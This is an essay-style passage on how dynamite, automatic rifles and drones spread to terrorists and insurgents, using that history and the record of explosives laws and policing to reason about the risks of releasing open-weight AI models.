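# What the spread of dynamite, automatic weapons and other lethal technologies to small groups teaches about releasing AI model weights

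## What does it mean for a lethal technology to spread to small groups?

Researchers call the movement of a technology from its first makers and users to other people *diffusion*. A "small group" here means a lone attacker, a cell, a gang or an armed organisation that is not part of a state. For most of modern history the deadliest weapons have belonged to states, largely because only states could pay for them, but some lethal technologies have spread to small groups. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a tool for mining and construction, and within two decades revolutionaries were using it against monarchs and police. The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in 1948 and at first kept it secret, but it later became the standard weapon of insurgents on several continents. Small groups have also used small drones, which shops sell to hobbyists, as weapons.

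The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, because some companies let anyone download their models.

### Model weights and the comparison with dynamite

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*. The developer adjusts the weights repeatedly during training until the model does its tasks well, then saves them in a file. The developer of a *closed* model keeps that file on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and suspend accounts. The developer of an *open-weight* model posts the file publicly. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, train it further and share copies, which the developer cannot recall.

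Open-weight models can come close to closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open-weight. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had released closed models that clearly outperformed their predecessors. The *capability lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one.

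In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of a book on terrorism and technology, the historian Randall Law described artificial intelligence, 3D printers and drones as this century's equivalents of dynamite, in both their benefits and their dangers. The likeness is mostly in how they are sold, since nearly all buyers want the product for legitimate work, and the seller knows little about any of them and loses control once the product changes hands. Another reviewer, the political scientist Jennifer Spindel, pointed out that Nobel collected no information on the groups that used dynamite in attacks, whereas drones from the Chinese maker DJI sent location data back to the company at every launch. In this respect, an open-weight model on its owner's own machine is like dynamite, while a closed model is like the drone. An open-weight model can also be used repeatedly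 and passed from one owner to the next, as a rifle can.

Unlike dynamite, which does physical damage by itself, a model gives its user information, computer code or labour. Except in attacks on computers, somebody still has to turn that into harm.

### Spread, attempts and deaths per attack

People who worry about a dangerous technology tend to talk about its "spread" as if that were the harm. It is only one of the quantities that matter. A rough identity keeps them apart:

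deaths = people with access × attempted attacks per person × deaths per attempt

Almost everyone on earth has access to a kitchen knife, but blades were the main weapon in only a little over 1 percent of terrorist attacks recorded from 1970 to 2020. Alruqi (2026), in *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, found 2,616 such attacks among the more than 200,000 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record. The median edged-weapon attack killed or wounded one person. Among attacks with complete casualty figures, 46,669 involved firearms and 84,521 involved explosives.

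The knife figures also show that deaths per attack, the last term of the identity, depend on who the attackers are and how many there are, as well as on the weapon. The average edged-weapon attack had more than five victims because the data include massacres by armed groups, many of them during the civil conflicts in Algeria and central Africa. Group attacks killed about 3.6 people each, while the 109 attacks by unaffiliated individuals killed 113 people, or about one each.

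Guns and bombs also differ in how many people they kill per attack. Newshub's *Terror attacks using guns kill more people, study finds* (2017) reported on a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study of nearly 3,000 attacks in Western countries over 14 years. Attackers used explosives in 49 percent of them and killed 0.4 people per attack. They used guns in fewer than 10 percent but killed 2.2 people per attack, which made up 55 percent of all the deaths. Counting only attacks would therefore make explosives look deadlier than guns. Death counts are also incomplete because they leave out the wounded. In Alruqi's worldwide data, explosives wounded between two and three people for each one they killed, while firearms killed more people than they wounded.

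A technology could substantially raise the death toll from terrorism without changing the typical attack, if it made the rare large attack a little more common. Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, found that attacks killing 21 or more people made up 3.5 percent of terrorist attacks and caused half of all the deaths. On those figures, one such attack kills, on average, nearly 28 times as many people as an attack below the threshold. A technology may also be used in hundreds of attacks and barely change the total number of deaths.

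For open-weight models, the number of downloads is a measure of access and of nothing else in the identity.

### What a tool adds, and what still stands in an attacker's way

*Uplift* is how much more an attacker can do with a given tool than the same attacker could do without it, using any other means they have. *Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Dynamite gave bombers a great deal of uplift over gunpowder, but once dozens of imitators were selling their own versions, another brand added almost no marginal risk. Even if each release in a long series adds very little to the one before, the total change can be large.

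Uplift matters most when the tool removes the obstacle that was stopping the attacker. Sometimes that obstacle is a *chokepoint*, which is a material, part, skill or supplier that an attacker needs and a state can control. Enriched uranium is the clearest example, since nobody can build a nuclear bomb with only motivation and published information. Sometimes the obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. *Policing Terrorism*, a 2008 US Justice Department guide by Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke, gives the example of attackers who fired a rocket-propelled grenade at an El Al airliner but hit a Yugoslav plane because they could not use the weapon well enough.

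Controls that make one weapon or material harder to get may also lead attackers to switch to another, which is called *substitution*. If substitution were complete, controls would achieve nothing. Newman and Clarke argue that it usually is not, and their main evidence comes from aircraft hijacking, where attackers could have switched to another place or method. Around 1973, American airports began to screen passengers and baggage, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers. Hijackings in the US fell from an average of 27 a year in 1971–72 to 9.4 a year in 1973–85. Hijackers do not seem to have moved to other countries or taken up bombs, since hijackings abroad also fell, from 33 a year to 22.7, and bombings of aircraft worldwide fell from 4.5 a year to 2.3.

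That is decent evidence, but it has two gaps. The screening and the agreement with Cuba came at about the same time, so we cannot separate their effects using these figures. The figures also cover only aviation, so they would miss would-be hijackers who turned to kidnapping. The same guide gives a counterexample. After a truck bomb failed to destroy the World Trade Center, al-Qaeda attacked it again with a different weapon. How much attackers substitute one method for another seems to depend on how determined they are and how good their next-best weapon is.

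### Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment

*Power to the People* (2020), by the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, gives the most developed account of which technologies small groups take up. The roundtable above reviews the book.

Cronin distinguishes between closed and open technologies. States or scientific elites restrict access to a *closed* technology, such as nuclear weapons, radar or battleships, through secrecy, patents and high cost. The public can buy, use and adapt an *open* one. According to *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020), closed technologies "proliferate" from state to state, and experts call them dual-use, meaning military and civilian. Open technologies "diffuse", as railways and radios did, and are multi-use, because people find purposes for them that the inventor never considered. Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* lists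 four kinds of user: professionals, professional consumers, hobbyists and ordinary consumers. Cronin sees the late nineteenth century, when a buyer in Oregon could get dynamite for 36 cents a pound, as the last open period comparable to the present one. Today's open technologies, in Cronin's view, include machine learning and simple forms of AI.

"Open" and "closed" describe who has access to a technology, and access can change. The Kalashnikov, the internet and satellite navigation all started out closed. The last two grew out of US government programmes, and the government deliberately opened such technologies to commercial development in the 1990s. With model weights the change can take an afternoon, because a developer only has to post a file.

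*Lethal empowerment* is Cronin's theory of which accessible technologies "hold the greatest potential to become popular tools for political violence". Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, lists the features the theory identifies. Violent groups look for technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective. They also favour technologies that are useful in many contexts, belong to a cluster of technologies that strengthen one another, carry symbolic weight and can be used in unexpected ways. None of these features requires a weapon to be better than what armies have. Cronin argues that these technologies matter because they help individuals mobilise others, strike further away and coordinate complicated operations, all of which once took an army.

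The cluster idea extends the theory to tools that don't kill by themselves. In an article for the Hudson Institute, the terrorism analysts Broekaert and Clarke use the idea to explain why the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses. In most plots, an AI model would likewise be used to support an attack with another weapon.

More than a decade earlier, Clarke and Newman had drawn up a list that overlaps heavily with Cronin's, with the acronym MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. "Removable" means portable, and "safe" means safe for the attacker. They wrote it to help police guess which conventional weapon an attacker would bring to a particular target, while Cronin wants to anticipate new technologies.

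| Cronin | MURDEROUS |
|---|---|
| Accessible | Obtainable |
| Cheap | no separate entry |
| Simple to use | Uncomplicated |
| Transportable | Removable |
| Concealable | Undetectable |
| Effective | Destructive, Reliable |
| Useful in many contexts | Multipurpose |
| Part of a cluster | no entry |
| Symbolically resonant | no entry |
| Open to unexpected uses | no entry |
| no entry | Enjoyable |
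| no entry | Safe |

Clarke and Newman consider availability perhaps the most important feature. They also conclude from "reliable" that attackers stay with weapons they know and mostly avoid unfamiliar ones unless nothing else can do the job. That conclusion is slightly at odds with Cronin's interest in novelty. Cronin accepts that most attackers still use guns and bombs but expects the range of weapons they use to widen.

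### Objections to the theory

Deborah Avant, a political scientist and one of the reviewers in Law and colleagues, objected that almost every feature on Cronin's list also makes a technology good for ordinary people, who want things that are cheap, simple, portable and adaptable. Rules written without regard to this could block the benefits along with the attacks. Cronin had already written in her book that regulation is not strangulation. Avant agreed, but thought this left open how to regulate a technology without strangling it. Cronin replied by calling for a middle way between repression and laissez-faire, which does not really answer the objection. If Avant is right, as she seems to be, the list identifies technologies that will be popular, and violent people will be a small share of their users. A high score is therefore a reason to look closely at a technology, but it cannot show that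 releasing it was a mistake.

Avant also asked why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov rather than other small arms. Cronin answered that the book was "not designed to be a randomized examination of all lethal technologies". It set out to explain why two technologies had an outsized effect on political violence when other, better ones did not. No other firearm had spread so far or carried as much symbolic meaning; the rifle is on the flag of Mozambique. Cronin added that the book does look at failures, including ballistite, guncotton and gelignite, explosives that were never adopted as widely as dynamite. This is a fair defence of the book as history, but weaker support for using its theory to forecast, because a theory built mainly on technologies that did spread has been tested against few cases that could prove it wrong.

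Nobody has yet properly tested either list empirically. Clarke and Newman said they made theirs by "trying to think like terrorists", and they expected research to refine it without overturning the basic idea. A proper test would score many technologies, including unsuccessful ones, before checking which ones attackers adopted. It would also have to weight each feature, since neither list provides a way to decide whether a cheap, simple weapon that is hard to hide ranks above an expensive one that is easy to hide.

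Cronin's expectations about AI in particular have held up poorly. According to Spindel's summary of the book, Cronin judged that non-state groups were unlikely to obtain or adopt full artificial intelligence and would use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems instead. By early 2025 anyone could download a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, though it is debatable whether such a model counts as "full" artificial intelligence.

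An open-weight model has most of Cronin's features. The file is free, although the hardware to run a large model is not. It is easy to copy and hide, and it has many uses. It has little symbolic weight, since a photograph of a rebel with a laptop would not have the force of one with a Kalashnikov. Most of the argument depends on whether the model is "effective". Cronin's list doesn't help answer that, because how much a model adds to an attack varies with what the attacker lacked before.

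## How did dynamite reach small groups, and how many did it kill?

For hundreds of years black powder was the only explosive on sale, and anyone who wanted to blow up something large needed a lot of it. In 1867 Irish nationalists in London set off gunpowder against the wall of Clerkenwell Prison to free one of their leaders. They used too much, brought down about sixty yards of wall and killed twelve people, as Kenna recounts in *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign and the Irish American Impetus for Dynamite Terror* (2011). Alfred Nobel patented dynamite the same year. The historian Mats Fridlund says in an interview for Baltic Worlds' *Acting Like a State* (2009) that a bomber could use dynamite to make something like a hand grenade, but would have needed a whole cask of gunpowder for the same effect.

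### Factories, imitators and falling prices

Nobel first sold nitroglycerine, which is much stronger than black powder but dangerous to move. Explosions destroyed his American factory after three years. Dynamite was nitroglycerine soaked into an absorbent earth, which made it stable enough to ship and handle. The economic historian Ragnhild Lundström, in *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies*, counts 16 explosives factories in 14 countries within ten years, all with Nobel as a shareholder or co-owner. In 1868 Nobel travelled around Britain with a suitcase full of dynamite, demonstrating it in the mining districts and inviting the press each time. A British company followed in 1871. Nobel and a French partner also set up a factory in France, even though the state had a monopoly on making explosives there.

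For most of the 1870s dynamite had no patent protection in Germany, and eight German firms besides Nobel's were soon making it. They also sold it in Britain and the British colonies, and prices fell. By the late 1870s Britain was the only country where patents fully protected dynamite. Elsewhere imitators mixed nitroglycerine with other stabilisers and sold the result under their own names. Boyd Brown, a reviewer in Law and colleagues, quotes Cronin's count of as many as 125 varieties.

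Mines and railways were the main customers for dynamite, and governments were reluctant to restrict something those industries valued so highly. According to Brown's summary of Cronin, governments remained reluctant even after a wave of accidents and attacks had shown how dangerous it was. Armies had little use for dynamite because they wanted explosives for long-range artillery, and it was too shattering and unstable for that. So a weapon that would frighten governments for decades reached the public through ordinary trade, without armies adopting it first.

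Cronin also mapped 1,291 reported bombings and found, according to Hammes, that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. This fits the idea that attackers used what was nearby, but manufacturers built their factories near mines, ports and industrial cities, where labour disputes and radical politics were also concentrated. A 150-mile radius is also so large that a few dozen such circles would cover most of industrial Europe. We therefore can't tell from the map how many of those bombings would have happened if the factories had been further away.

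### Better explosives and an earlier bomb

In the mid-1870s Nobel brought out gelignite, also called blasting gelatine, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Alfred Nobel* describes as more flexible and more powerful than dynamite. Nobel expected it to eliminate the competition, but Lundström explains that customers hesitated, as did the managers of several dynamite companies, including Nobel's own British one.

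Ballistite, one of the other two failures Cronin discusses, was a smokeless powder for firearms, so mines had no reason to stock it. Guncotton, the other, is harder to explain because attackers did occasionally use it. A bomb sent to a Brooklyn judge on New Year's Eve 1873 contained some, though it failed to go off. The most likely explanation is that attackers used whatever was widely on sale, and that gelignite arrived after dynamite already had factories, customers and a reputation. This is an inference from the sales history, not from anything the bombers wrote about their choices.

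Political attackers had a famous bomb before dynamite existed. In January 1858 the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw three homemade bombs at the carriage of the French emperor, Napoleon III, outside the Paris opera. They killed 8 people and wounded 156, but the emperor survived. *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"* (Crossland, 2021) traces the later use of the design. The bomb fitted in a pocket, burst on impact and was simple to assemble. Polish insurgents threw one at a Russian general in Warsaw in 1863, and someone threw two at the ruler of Egypt in 1866.

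The Orsini bomb had nearly every feature on Cronin's list, including the symbolic ones. Newspapers used the name for almost any explosive device and reported huge hidden stocks of them. After the fall of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city in the spring of 1871, a police official there claimed to have seized 24,000 of the bombs. Yet Crossland finds that people hardly used the bomb in the 1870s, and that the authorities claimed to have foiled more plots than there were explosions. One bomb went off in central Rome in 1872 and killed nobody. Another, thrown into a crowd in Florence in 1878, killed at most two people.

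So a weapon can be cheap, simple, easy to hide and notorious, and still kill few people. The Orsini bomb had no industry producing it. Orsini had found an engineer in Birmingham to make the casings, and an accomplice had bought the ingredients for the filling. Anyone who wanted to copy him had to do the same, whereas manufacturers produced dynamite by the ton for digging tunnels.

The Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") combined the two technologies to kill Tsar Alexander II in March 1881. Its chief bomb maker, Nikolai Kibalchich, kept Orsini's idea of a thrown bomb that burst on impact but used dynamite in it. In 1893, long after dynamite had become the more famous weapon, the anarchist Santiago Salvador still used Orsini bombs to kill at least thirty people in Barcelona, by Crossland's count.

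### The first campaigns

Narodnaya Volya was the first group to build a sustained campaign around the new explosives. It came out of a movement that had tried to educate the peasantry and had ended in mass arrests. In August 1879 its leaders "sentenced" the Tsar to death, and in November they tried to blow up his train at three places on its way back from the Crimea. Schenk (2010), in *Attacking the Empire's Achilles Heels*, describes how members rented houses beside the line, got one of their own hired as a railway guard and dug a 40-metre tunnel near Moscow. The team near Odessa left when the Tsar's travel plans changed. The second mine didn't go off because someone had connected it wrongly. The third derailed the train carrying the Tsar's servants instead of his own, and nobody was seriously hurt.

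The group boasted in its newspaper, accurately, about the money, labour and technical knowledge that had gone into the attack. Even with dynamite's advantage over gunpowder, killing the Tsar was not easy. Besides explosives, the group needed months of work, false identities, informants and luck, and it took seven attempts.

The group chose dynamite for its symbolism as well as its power. Fridlund recounts a discussion in which one member proposed a knife or a pistol. The others wanted dynamite because it would show that the assassination was a new kind of politics and not just another regicide. They thought of themselves as people of science, and dynamite was a product of science. They also wanted to spare bystanders, so they built bombs with a very small burst radius, even though the thrower would probably die as well.

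The Fenians, Irish nationalists based largely in the United States, bombed British cities with dynamite from January 1881 to January 1885 to frighten the public into putting pressure on the government. A bomb on London's underground railway in 1883 injured 70 people. The campaign ended with three almost simultaneous explosions, at the Tower of London, in the crypt at Westminster and in the chamber of the House of Commons. Between 1881 and 1896, Irish organisations used small units of two to twelve members for this work (Osborne, 2013, *The Terrorist Cell*). American organisers recruited many of the bombers and sent them across the Atlantic.

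In Kenna's account, some Fenians concluded that force worked after William Gladstone, the prime minister, said publicly that the Clerkenwell explosion had persuaded him to address Irish grievances. Newspapers, cheap scientific journals and lecture tours then convinced them that they had the means to use it, and they took up dynamite. John Finerty, a Fenian and a congressman from Illinois, declared that "one skilled scientist is worth an army".

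The Fenian leader Jeremiah O'Donovan Rossa helped found a "dynamite school" in Brooklyn, which charged $30 for a month's course. Its star teacher, billed as a Russian explosives expert called Professor Mezzeroff, was really an Irishman named Smith or Rodgers. By the early 1880s at least four graduates were active in Britain and Ireland. The school suggests that dynamite spread through teaching as well as through sales of the finished product. The organisers wanted people who could make explosives where they would use them, and they thought the modest amount of tacit knowledge this required could be taught in a month.

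The delay between dynamite going on sale and its use by each group was longer than the alarm of the time would suggest:

| Campaign | Began | Years after the 1867 patent |
|---|---|---|
| Narodnaya Volya's attacks on the Tsar | 1879 | 12 |
| Fenian bombings in Britain | 1881 | 14 |
| Anarchist bombings in Paris | 1892 | 25 |
| Mass terrorism in the Russian Empire | 1905 | 38 |

A shortage of dynamite does not explain these delays. Britain had its own dynamite company from 1871, ten years before the first Fenian bombs. Kenna lists bombs that Americans used in private and political quarrels between 1873 and 1876. The ones whose contents he records were made with gunpowder or guncotton, though dynamite had been on the market for years.

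Factors other than access to dynamite seem to have delayed the Fenians. In September 1875 a letter to a New York newspaper proposed a fund for attacks on Britain, but many in the movement opposed the idea as dishonourable. Ireland then had terrible harvests in 1878 and 1879, mass evictions and a new wave of angry emigrants. The time between dynamite going on sale and the first bombing campaign therefore reflects how long a group took to want and organise one, as well as how long the technology took to spread.

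### Propaganda of the deed, newspapers and migration

By the 1890s the people most closely associated with dynamite were anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state. They called political violence "propaganda of the deed", believing that a dramatic act would spread their message better than speeches or pamphlets. Cronin, replying to the reviewers in Law and colleagues, traces the idea to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane, who wrote in 1857 that "ideas result from deeds, not the latter from the former". Pisacane wrote this ten years before Nobel patented dynamite, so the strategy did not grow out of the explosive. At first the term also covered more than bombing. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* quotes a well-known 1880 statement of the idea by the anarchist Carlo Cafiero, which lists speech, writing, the sword, dynamite and sometimes the ballot among its methods.

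The new mass-market newspapers gave anarchist propaganda an audience. In *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, the historian Richard Bach Jensen (2009) argues that anarchists carried out some astonishing attacks, but that with one or two exceptions no conspiracy of any size lay behind them. Newspapers linked unrelated events, many of which had nothing to do with anarchism, and created the myth of a single force sweeping the world. Governments and some anarchists believed it. In British India, officials and reporters called nationalist bombers "anarchists", although anarchism had little influence on them.

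Jensen (2014), writing about his book *The Battle against Anarchist Terrorism*, compares reactions to dynamite with later reactions to the atomic bomb. Much of the fear was of lone attackers who were unknown to the police, belonged to no group the police were watching, and might strike at any moment.

Jensen (2015), in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, examined the biographies of 27 Italian anarchists involved in attacks between 1881 and 1914. Fifteen had spent time abroad first, but only three or four of them had become anarchists after leaving Italy, and most of the others were already radicals when they left. The clearest case of someone who became an anarchist abroad was Luigi Lucheni, who killed the Empress of Austria in Geneva in 1898. He had previously supported the Italian monarchy and had been in Switzerland for about three and a half months. Many people at the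 time nevertheless blamed migration for anarchist violence, and Italian newspapers claimed that their countrymen left home as honest workers and learned anarchism abroad.

Migration thus moved violent people more than it created them, and their arrival did not reliably bring violence. Argentina took in huge numbers of Italians, some of them anarchists, but had no anarchist terrorism in the 1890s. Anarchist attacks came there in 1909 and 1910.

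### How many people died

Anarchists carried out attacks in 16 countries, and outside Russia they killed surprisingly few people. Jensen's 2009 article gives at least 160 dead and about 500 injured between 1880 and 1914. His later article gives more than 220 dead and over 750 injured, but it starts in 1878 and includes attacks by "alleged" anarchists. Both totals come to five or six deaths a year across Europe, the Americas and Australia. Neither includes deaths caused by the Fenians, who were not anarchists.

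Dynamite caused only some of these deaths, since Jensen's figures include people killed with guns and daggers. The most famous victims show how much a determined attacker could do without explosives. Between 1894 and 1901, anarchists stabbed or shot dead a French president, a Spanish prime minister, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president.

Bombs made more of a difference against crowds. Jensen calls the deadly bombing of cafés, opera houses and religious processions almost unprecedented, and attacks that deadly would have been hard to carry out with a revolver. But death tolls varied widely, from dozens in Salvador's attack in Barcelona to none when Auguste Vaillant bombed the French parliament about a month later.

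Some of the worst bombings came after Jensen's count ends. In September 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people and wounded over 300, according to Hammes. Later counts that include people who died of their injuries put the dead at 38. Even by Hammes's figure, the explosion killed nearly a fifth as many people as Jensen's lower count for all anarchist attacks outside Russia over 35 years. Most accounts say the wagon carrying the bomb was loaded with dynamite, but nobody was ever convicted, so investigators had to infer the type of explosive from the damage and debris.

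Hammes also counts 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. He notes that by 1908 the *New York Times* was reporting a bombing every month in Chicago alone. Both figures can be right only if many of the Chicago bombings were not the work of anarchists or unionists. Criminals could also buy dynamite, and totals limited to political violence leave out their use of it.

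### Russia after 1905

Geifman (1993), in *Thou Shalt Kill*, the standard history of revolutionary terrorism in the Russian Empire, finds that extremists killed or wounded over 17,000 people there in the empire's last decades. Jensen cites the same figure for 1901 to 1916, along with 4,000 political murders in 1906 and 1907 alone. The 17,000 figure is between 17 and 26 times the number of people anarchists killed or injured in the rest of the world, and it covers about half as much time.

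The comparison is rough, because Geifman counts killings by all revolutionaries and Jensen only those by anarchists. It is also unclear how many of the Russian victims were killed by anarchists. Geifman estimates that anarchists committed at least half of the 4,000 murders, or at least 2,000 in two years. Jensen's 2015 article suggests only that the worldwide anarchist total, including Russia, "may be over 1,000". Even on the most cautious reading, Russia had far more of these killings than anywhere else.

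Dynamite cannot explain the difference, because Russian revolutionaries had been using it since around 1880. Jensen finds no anarchist terrorism in Russia before the revolution of 1905, when central authority temporarily collapsed and parts of the country were close to civil war. In *Terrorism in Russian Poland*, Fischer von Weikersthal (2016) finds that a disproportionate number of the empire's attacks took place in Warsaw, Łódź and other Polish cities, and attributes this to reviving Polish nationalism and to repression by a government that regarded Poles as unreliable.

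According to figures from the Israeli outlet Sderot Media, which match Geifman's, about 35 attacks in Russia killed nearly 100 people from the 1870s to the end of the century, or almost three per attack. For the last 17 years of the empire, the outlet counts 23,000 attacks and about 17,000 people killed or wounded, or fewer than one per attack. Attacks became hundreds of times more frequent while the average attack became less deadly. In terms of the identity in the first section, nearly all of the increase in harm came from more people making more attempts.

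The killing does not seem to have come from a desire for publicity, either. By 1907 attacks were so common that Russian newspapers no longer reported each one in detail, and many ran a regular column for them. Propaganda of the deed makes little sense when attacks get so little coverage, yet the killing continued.

A smaller comparison, within Western Europe, also suggests that the supply of dynamite did not decide how badly a country suffered from anarchist bombings. Britain largely escaped them in the 1890s, even though Lundström describes its mining industry as by far the largest potential market for dynamite in Europe and London was home to a great many anarchist exiles. Jensen attributes this to stable institutions, popular leaders, the largest organised labour movement in the world and good police work. Spain, which had a fast-growing mining industry and a thriving dynamite company,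 had the bloodiest anarchist bombings of the decade.

The technology could still have mattered. Weapons were improving throughout the period, and Fridlund thinks that small, powerful revolvers mattered as much as dynamite. In 1878 Vera Zasulich shot the governor of St Petersburg with a new pocket revolver that fitted under her shawl, although she already owned a large military one. Her first shot misfired, and Fridlund has found many other attackers who needed more than one shot. He asks whether the wave of violence would have happened if the revolver had come 20 years later, but concedes that the question can't be answered. The same is true of dynamite, because comparing countries that all had it can show why some suffered more than others, but not how many people would have died without it.

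## Which responses to dynamite terrorism worked?

Governments responded by controlling dynamite, improving their police, cracking down on radicals and making reforms that gave discontented workers other outlets. Most countries combined several of these, so when violence fell, it is seldom clear which one worked.

### Controls on dynamite

Britain regulated dynamite six years before the first Fenian dynamite bombs. The *Explosives Act 1875* allowed people to make explosives only in licensed factories. An applicant had to send the government a scale plan of the site and then get the local authority's consent, after a hearing where neighbours could object. Shopkeepers had to register their premises every year, and they could not sell explosives in the street or to a child who looked under 13. The act also required importers of dynamite to get a licence and let the government ban any explosive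 it thought too dangerous.

These were mainly safety rules, with long passages on smoking, lightning conductors and the pockets in workmen's clothes. William Harcourt, the home secretary, told the House of Commons in April 1883 that the act was aimed at carelessness, not crime. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he pointed out that any private person could keep 15 pounds of dynamite, so a lodging house with ten residents could hold 150. Local authorities could not refuse to register anyone. Police in Birmingham were then holding a man for making his own explosive, and Harcourt said the man could demand a licence to keep 60 pounds of dynamite if they released him.

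Harcourt was introducing a new bill, which both Houses passed that same night. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that the Commons barely challenged it, though Lord Salisbury denounced it in the Lords. Under the old law, a person who possessed explosives with intent to commit a felony faced two years in prison. The *Explosive Substances Act 1883* raised the maximum to 20 years for anyone who meant to endanger life or seriously damage property. It also set a maximum of 14 years for holding explosives in suspicious circumstances, unless the holder could show a lawful purpose. Harcourt compared this rule to burglary law, which already required a man found at night with a picklock to explain it. The act counted ingredients and equipment as explosives too, because otherwise a bomb maker could keep the ingredients in separate rooms and stay within the law. British prosecutors still use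 the act, and the Crown Prosecution Service includes that wide definition in its guidance.

The government also issued orders requiring anyone who kept dynamite to have a certificate from the police or magistrates, who granted it free to people they thought fit. In May 1883 Joseph Cowen, the MP for Newcastle, asked whether Harcourt knew that sales of explosives had fallen by half in some mining districts. According to Hansard, Harcourt replied that nearly all the complaints came from manufacturers, not from users. Neither man was neutral about the burden of the rules. Harcourt also admitted that the government did not know how people obtained dynamite, so it could not have known how much of the bombers' supply the certificates would cut off.

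Germany passed a stricter law in June 1884. *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossh. Baden* (Schlusser, 1904), a handbook of building and fire regulations, reprints most of it. Nobody could make, sell, possess or import explosives without police permission, which the police could withdraw. Makers and dealers had to record where their stock came from and where it went, so the police could trace a particular supply as well as check who was fit to hold it. Possession without permission carried a prison sentence of three months to two years. Bombers faced much heavier penalties, and The Spectator reported in May 1884 that the bill allowed courts to execute those who had reason to expect a death.

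The United States had no comparable federal law for another 33 years, until Congress passed one in October 1917, six months after the country entered the First World War. It required licences and records but applied only during a war or national emergency, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. In October 1970, Congress replaced it with the *Organized Crime Control Act of 1970, Title XI*, which set up a permanent system of licences and user permits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1437 Federal Explosives Statutes* explains that Congress meant the new federal crimes to supplement state prosecutions after a series of bombings in the late 1960s. People who bought explosives in their own state still did not need a federal permit until 2003.

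| Law | Who needed permission | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1875 | Makers, importers of dynamite and owners of large stores | Anyone could keep 15 pounds of dynamite |
| Britain, 1883 | Anyone keeping dynamite | The certificates did not cover gunpowder |
| Germany, 1884 | Anyone making, selling, holding or importing explosives | Exemption for explosives used mainly in guns |
| United States, 1917 | Makers, sellers and holders | Applied only in war or national emergency |
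| United States, 1970 | Makers, dealers, importers and interstate buyers | Purchases within one state |

Fenian bombings went on for 21 months after Britain brought in its new law controlling explosives, and included both the Underground bomb and the triple attack of January 1885. The Fenians were unusually hard to cut off because they had people trained to make explosives and a base in America.

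A comparison across countries gives slightly more support to controls. Jensen lists Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium as passing laws against the criminal use of explosives in the 1880s. He lists the countries where anarchists set off bombs in the years before the mid-1890s as France, Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Italy. Only Belgium is on both lists. But the countries that passed these early laws were in northern and central Europe and differed from Spain and Italy in many other ways. With so few countries to compare, the pattern is weak evidence that explosives laws prevented bombings.

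### Police and informers

In 1883 London's Metropolitan Police formed a unit to counter the Fenians. It became the Special Branch, a secret political police that also guarded important people, and it moved on to anarchists in the 1890s. Jensen credits it with preventing several anarchist bombings and notes that no anarchist assaulted a monarch or statesman on British soil.

Police elsewhere often did not know whom to watch. Most countries did not require passports, and few police forces used fingerprints. In July 1900 an Italian immigrant who had sailed home from Paterson, New Jersey, killed King Umberto. Few American towns had more anarchists than Paterson, but its police chief, who spoke no Italian, told reporters that it had none.

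Until then Italy had posted only one policeman abroad to coordinate its informers, in Paris. From October 1900 it sent officers to New York and Buenos Aires, and later to London, Brazil, Egypt, Switzerland, southern France and Vermont, where Italian anarchists worked in the stone quarries. The officers watched the emigrant communities and paid informers within them. Jensen thinks only Russia had a larger network.

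The network seems to have prevented some attacks. In June 1906 police in Ancona found several bombs in an anarchist barber's shop, and two weeks later three more near a railway line the king was due to use. In 1911 Italian consuls in Geneva and New York helped the police arrest three anarchists who had apparently planned to attack the king at an exhibition in Turin. Two of them had just arrived from New York with weapons and explosives. By contrast, the Italian police never found out who had bombed the parliament building and two ministries in 1894.

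These cases are the best evidence for any of the four responses, because they connect police work to particular bombs and people. But there are only a handful of them, and Italian *agents provocateurs* (undercover agents who encourage a crime in order to expose it) were partly responsible for some of the plots the police foiled.

Informers also caused attacks. In 1902 an informer whom the Italian police in London had just dismissed used their money to buy a revolver and travel to Brussels, where he fired three shots at the king of Belgium. In Barcelona a paid informer named Joan Rull planted bombs that he was supposed to help the authorities find. In 1911 a double agent got into the Kiev opera with a ticket from the police and killed the Russian prime minister.

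Better bodyguards were a simpler improvement. Italy created a special unit to protect its king in 1900, and the Secret Service took over the full-time protection of American presidents after an anarchist shot President William McKinley at a public reception in 1901. In 1912 Antonio D'Alba shot at King Victor Emmanuel III in Rome and missed, and an escort on a bicycle overpowered him before he could fire at the king again. Bodyguards could not protect people in cafés, theatres and processions, where bombs did the most damage.

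### The Rome and St Petersburg agreements

In 1898 an Italian murdered the Austrian empress in Switzerland, which led governments to hold the first international conference against terrorism. It met in secret in Rome that November and December, and every European state took part. The French ambassador thought the final document was "not worth the paper" it was written on.

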